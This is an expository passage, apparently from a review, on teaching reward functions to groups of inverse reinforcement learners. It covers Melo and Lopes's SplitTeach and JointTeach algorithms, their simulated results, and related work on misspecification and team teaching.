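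Different discount factors can also make different policies optimal under the true reward. In the chain, a learner with $\gamma$ below 0.5 should take action b in state 1 even if action a always works, because a reward of 1 after one step is worth more to it than a reward of 2 after two steps.

A learner that assumes the teacher shares its discount factor can miss part of the reward, as well as mistake impatience for a preference. Suppose the reward might include 9 for entering a certain state and −10 for leaving it one step later. For a teacher with $\gamma = 0.9$ these cancel exactly, so its behaviour does not reveal whether the reward includes them. A learner with $\gamma = 0.5$ would gain 4 from each visit if it does, so it needs to know. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner using a model of behaviour that is unaffected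 by potential shaping, such as the maximum causal entropy model, is not robust to any error in the discount factor. Restricting the reward to a few known features may help here too.

Even small errors in the learner's model of its teacher can matter. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards that rank policies in almost opposite orders can produce almost identical behaviour under any continuous model. For a softmax agent, this happens when both rewards consist almost entirely of potential shaping, so the agent acts nearly at random.

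The third fact is that two learners with the same dynamics and discount factor recover the same reward if their reward features span the same space, even if the features themselves differ. Such learners assign the same values to all states, and each then looks for the closest reward that its features can express. If the features span different spaces, the learners may recover different rewards. In Melo and Lopes's example, both learners find that one state is slightly worse than the rest, but one learner has a feature that groups this state with a second state, and the other has a feature that groups it with a third. They therefore assign lower rewards to different sets of states. The rest of the analysis excludes such cases by assuming that every learner's features can express any reward, which implies a teaching risk of 0.

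### When one demonstration can teach both

Melo and Lopes conclude that two learners with different optimal policies cannot, "in general", learn a compatible reward from the same demonstration. In their proof, they choose a state where the learners' best actions differ. If the demonstration includes that state, one learner copies the wrong action. If it doesn't, Melo and Lopes assume that both learners will consider the two actions equally good there, as happens in the chain.

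But a learner can have a clear preference in a state that the teacher never showed. Suppose there are two rooms, a warm one with a reward of 1 and a cold one with a reward of 0, and each has two buttons. In the cold room, button 1 takes either learner to the warm room and button 2 does nothing. In the warm room, A stays by pressing button 1 and B stays by pressing button 2, while the other button sends them to the cold room. The learners' optimal policies therefore differ, but a single example of pressing button 1 in the cold room teaches both perfectly, because both conclude that the warm room is better and each knows which button will keep it there.

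These learners differ in their dynamics in the same way as the pair in the first negative fact. They learn different policies from the same demonstration, as they should.

The words "in general" are therefore essential. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019), an earlier version of the work, omits them and states that a common demonstration can succeed if and only if the optimal policies are the same. The 2021 paper still includes a corollary that equal policies are necessary, which the example of the two rooms contradicts. Equal policies are sufficient, at least when each state has a single best action and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, because the teacher can then show everyone the best action in every state. A shorter demonstration may be enough for only some of the learners.

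The proof does show that a successful common demonstration must leave out any state where the learners need different actions. The learners then have to work out what to do in those states from the rest of the demonstration. They can do this in the two rooms, where they only need to know which room is better. In the chain, the right choice in state 1 depends on how much better state 5 is than state 3, and no action in another state reveals that.

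### Why the reward itself is not the obstacle

A single reward would give both learners on the chain the right policy. Suppose they know that only states 3 and 5 have a reward. Learner A should take action a if the ratio of state 5's reward to state 3's is more than 1.11, and learner B should take action b if that ratio is less than 3.22. The true ratio is 2, so either learner would act correctly if it knew the ratio was between 1.11 and 3.22.

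The teacher could convey this range by showing every learner both demonstrations, action a for A and action b for B, and saying which learner each is for. The learners would also need to know each other's dynamics. Rolland and colleagues use the same effect with several teachers and one learner. In Melo and Lopes's model, differences between the learners are harmful because each learner interprets every demonstration as if it were meant for its own dynamics.

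Comparisons between trajectories would also work, although Larian and colleagues do not consider mixed classes. The features along a trajectory add up to the same total whatever the dynamics, so a comparison puts the same constraint on every learner with the same features and discount factor. For example, the teacher could rank reaching state 5 without any failed attempts above going straight to state 3, and rank both above reaching state 5 after six failed attempts. The learners would then know the ratio is between 1.11 and 2.09.

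In supervised learning, a common lesson is much easier to find because a labelled example gives direct information about the concept. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* proves that a teacher who fully knows the students' learning dynamics can teach a target concept to a whole class with $O(\min\{d,N\}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon})$ examples, even if the students start from different states and learn at different rates. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $N$ is the number of students and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error. The bound stops growing with class size once there are as many students as dimensions.

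### SplitTeach

If no common demonstration works, the teacher can still share part of the lesson. Melo and Lopes propose an algorithm called SplitTeach:

1. The teacher works out a short demonstration $\mathcal{D}_\ell$ for each learner $\ell$, using Brown and Niekum's method for removing redundant examples.
2. It shows the whole class the examples that appear in every one of these demonstrations.
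3. It shows each learner the rest of that learner's own demonstration.

Each learner sees what it would have seen in individual lessons, so it learns equally well. With $L$ learners, the teacher presents each shared example once instead of $L$ times. On the chain, learner A needs to see action a in state 1 and action b in state 2, while learner B needs to see b in both. SplitTeach shows b in state 2 once to both learners and gives each a separate example for state 1, so it presents three examples instead of four.

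SplitTeach can miss examples that learners could share. In the two rooms, the right button in the warm room would teach either learner as much as button 1 in the cold room. If the algorithm happens to pick the warm room for both learners, it finds no common example and gives two individual lessons when one shared example would be enough. With three or more learners, it also repeats examples that only some of them share. Melo and Lopes note that teaching subgroups would save more effort, but finding the best subgroups is a hard combinatorial problem.

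### JointTeach

JointTeach gives the class a single demonstration and accepts some loss. It looks for the demonstration that minimises

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|v^*_\ell - v_\ell(\mathcal{D})\big\|^2,$$

where $v^*_\ell$ lists the most true reward that learner $\ell$ could earn from each state, and $v_\ell(\mathcal{D})$ lists what it earns after seeing $\mathcal{D}$. Like AWARE-BIL's problem, this one is not convex. Melo and Lopes suggest starting the search from the optimal values of one learner or from the average across learners.

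For the chain with $p = 0.05$, the sum of squared losses is 11.7 if the teacher shows a in state 1, 51.8 if it shows b, and 13.1 if it shows nothing there. JointTeach should therefore show a, and the entire loss is then B's. Squaring gives large losses more weight, but it doesn't guarantee that every learner does reasonably well.

Melo and Lopes also bound the difference in performance between two learners that adopt the same policy. Like the bound for a single learner with mismatched dynamics, it grows with the difference between the transition probabilities. But it does not measure the harm done by the common demonstration. When both learners take a, A earns 10.6 more than B, whereas B could have earned only 3.4 more from its own lesson. The other 7.2 comes from B's less reliable action.

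### Six simulated classes

Melo and Lopes compared their algorithms with individual lessons and with a teacher that treats everyone as a copy of learner A or of learner B. Five of their six scenarios had two learners:

- **Brushing teeth:** one learner cannot hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time.
- **Addition:** one learner can remember the carry digit, while the other often forgets it unless it writes it down.
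- **Random:** the decision processes have 5 to 20 states, 3 to 5 actions and random dynamics and rewards.
- **Discounting:** the learners face the chain with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.01.
- **Two routes:** the learners can reach a goal directly or through another state, and different actions work best for them.
- **Three learners:** two of the learners in the tooth-brushing task cannot hold both objects and one can.

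Effort is the number of examples the teacher presents divided by the number of states. All the methods that use one common demonstration required the same effort. Individual lessons and SplitTeach left no loss, so the table gives losses only for the common demonstrations, averaged over 100 runs:

| Scenario | Effort: individual | Effort: SplitTeach | Effort: common | Loss: as for A | Loss: as for B | Loss: JointTeach |
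|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 17.0 | 2.2 |
| Addition | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Discounting | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Two routes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Three learners | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 3.0 |

SplitTeach reduced the effort in every scenario except the one with two routes. According to the paper's text, it did not reduce the effort in the addition and discounting scenarios, which contradicts these figures but matches the results of the 2019 version. JointTeach was never worse than picking one learner and ignoring the other. It cut the loss by 80% in the scenario with two routes, but left about half the loss with random decision processes.

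The zero loss in the discounting scenario is misleading. JointTeach gets the same result as showing every learner the patient learner's demonstration, so the impatient learner apparently learns to take a in state 1 and loses 98% of the total reward it could get from there. That loss rounds to zero only because a discount factor of 0.01 gives future rewards so little weight that the impatient learner's best total from state 1 is about 0.01, compared with 16.2 for the patient learner. Lopes and Melo had measured losses as a share of the best possible value, and by that measure the ranking is reversed, with an average loss of 49% for the patient learner's demonstration and 20% for the impatient learner's. A teacher of learners with different discount factors therefore has to decide how to compare their losses before it can choose a compromise.

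### What the teacher must know about the class

Both algorithms require the teacher to know the true reward and every learner's dynamics, discount factor and features. The teacher must also know that every learner uses the inference method described above and computes its solution exactly. Melo and Lopes sketch, but do not test, a version of JointTeach for learners that make small errors. It minimises the loss under the worst errors of a given size.

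They acknowledge that a teacher would rarely know all this about people. They suggest that the teacher could instead use a distribution over the kinds of student it may face to decide between group and individual lessons, perhaps after some interaction. Computation is less of a problem for SplitTeach. It solves one decision process per learner and then a series of linear programs to remove redundant examples, all in polynomial time.

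### Teams that differ in learning ability

Later work has studied mixed groups whose members differ but can still share a common lesson. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) simulates teams of three people who learn a delivery robot's reward function from demonstrations. The robot has to cross or avoid rubble and can recharge its battery on the way. All three people try to predict the same robot, so the right answer is the same for each of them, and they differ only in how well they learn from demonstrations. A proficient learner puts about 81% of its belief on rewards consistent with a demonstration, and a novice about 70%. These figures are estimates from an earlier study with people.

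The teacher taught one concept at a time, such as the penalty for rubble relative to the penalty for a step. In each round, the team saw demonstrations, took a test and received feedback. The team moved on only when all three members had learned the concept. The teacher chose demonstrations to suit one of four models: the member who knew the least, the member who knew the most, the beliefs all members shared, or the beliefs at least one member held.

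Across 300 simulated teams of three, shared lessons took 7.67 rounds on average, while teaching the members one after another took 17.13 rounds, or 5.7 per person. A shared lesson therefore lasted about a third longer than an individual one, as one would expect if the team has to wait for its slowest member. The members' final knowledge did not differ significantly between the two methods.

None of the four models was best for every team. Teams of three novices learned more when the teacher adapted to one member's beliefs, and teams of three proficient learners did better when it adapted to the beliefs of the team as a whole. In mixed teams, the differences were not significant. Jayaraman and colleagues recommend that the teacher estimate the members' proficiency during the lesson and adjust its strategy. They tested only one task, and the learners were all simulated and did not talk to one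 another.
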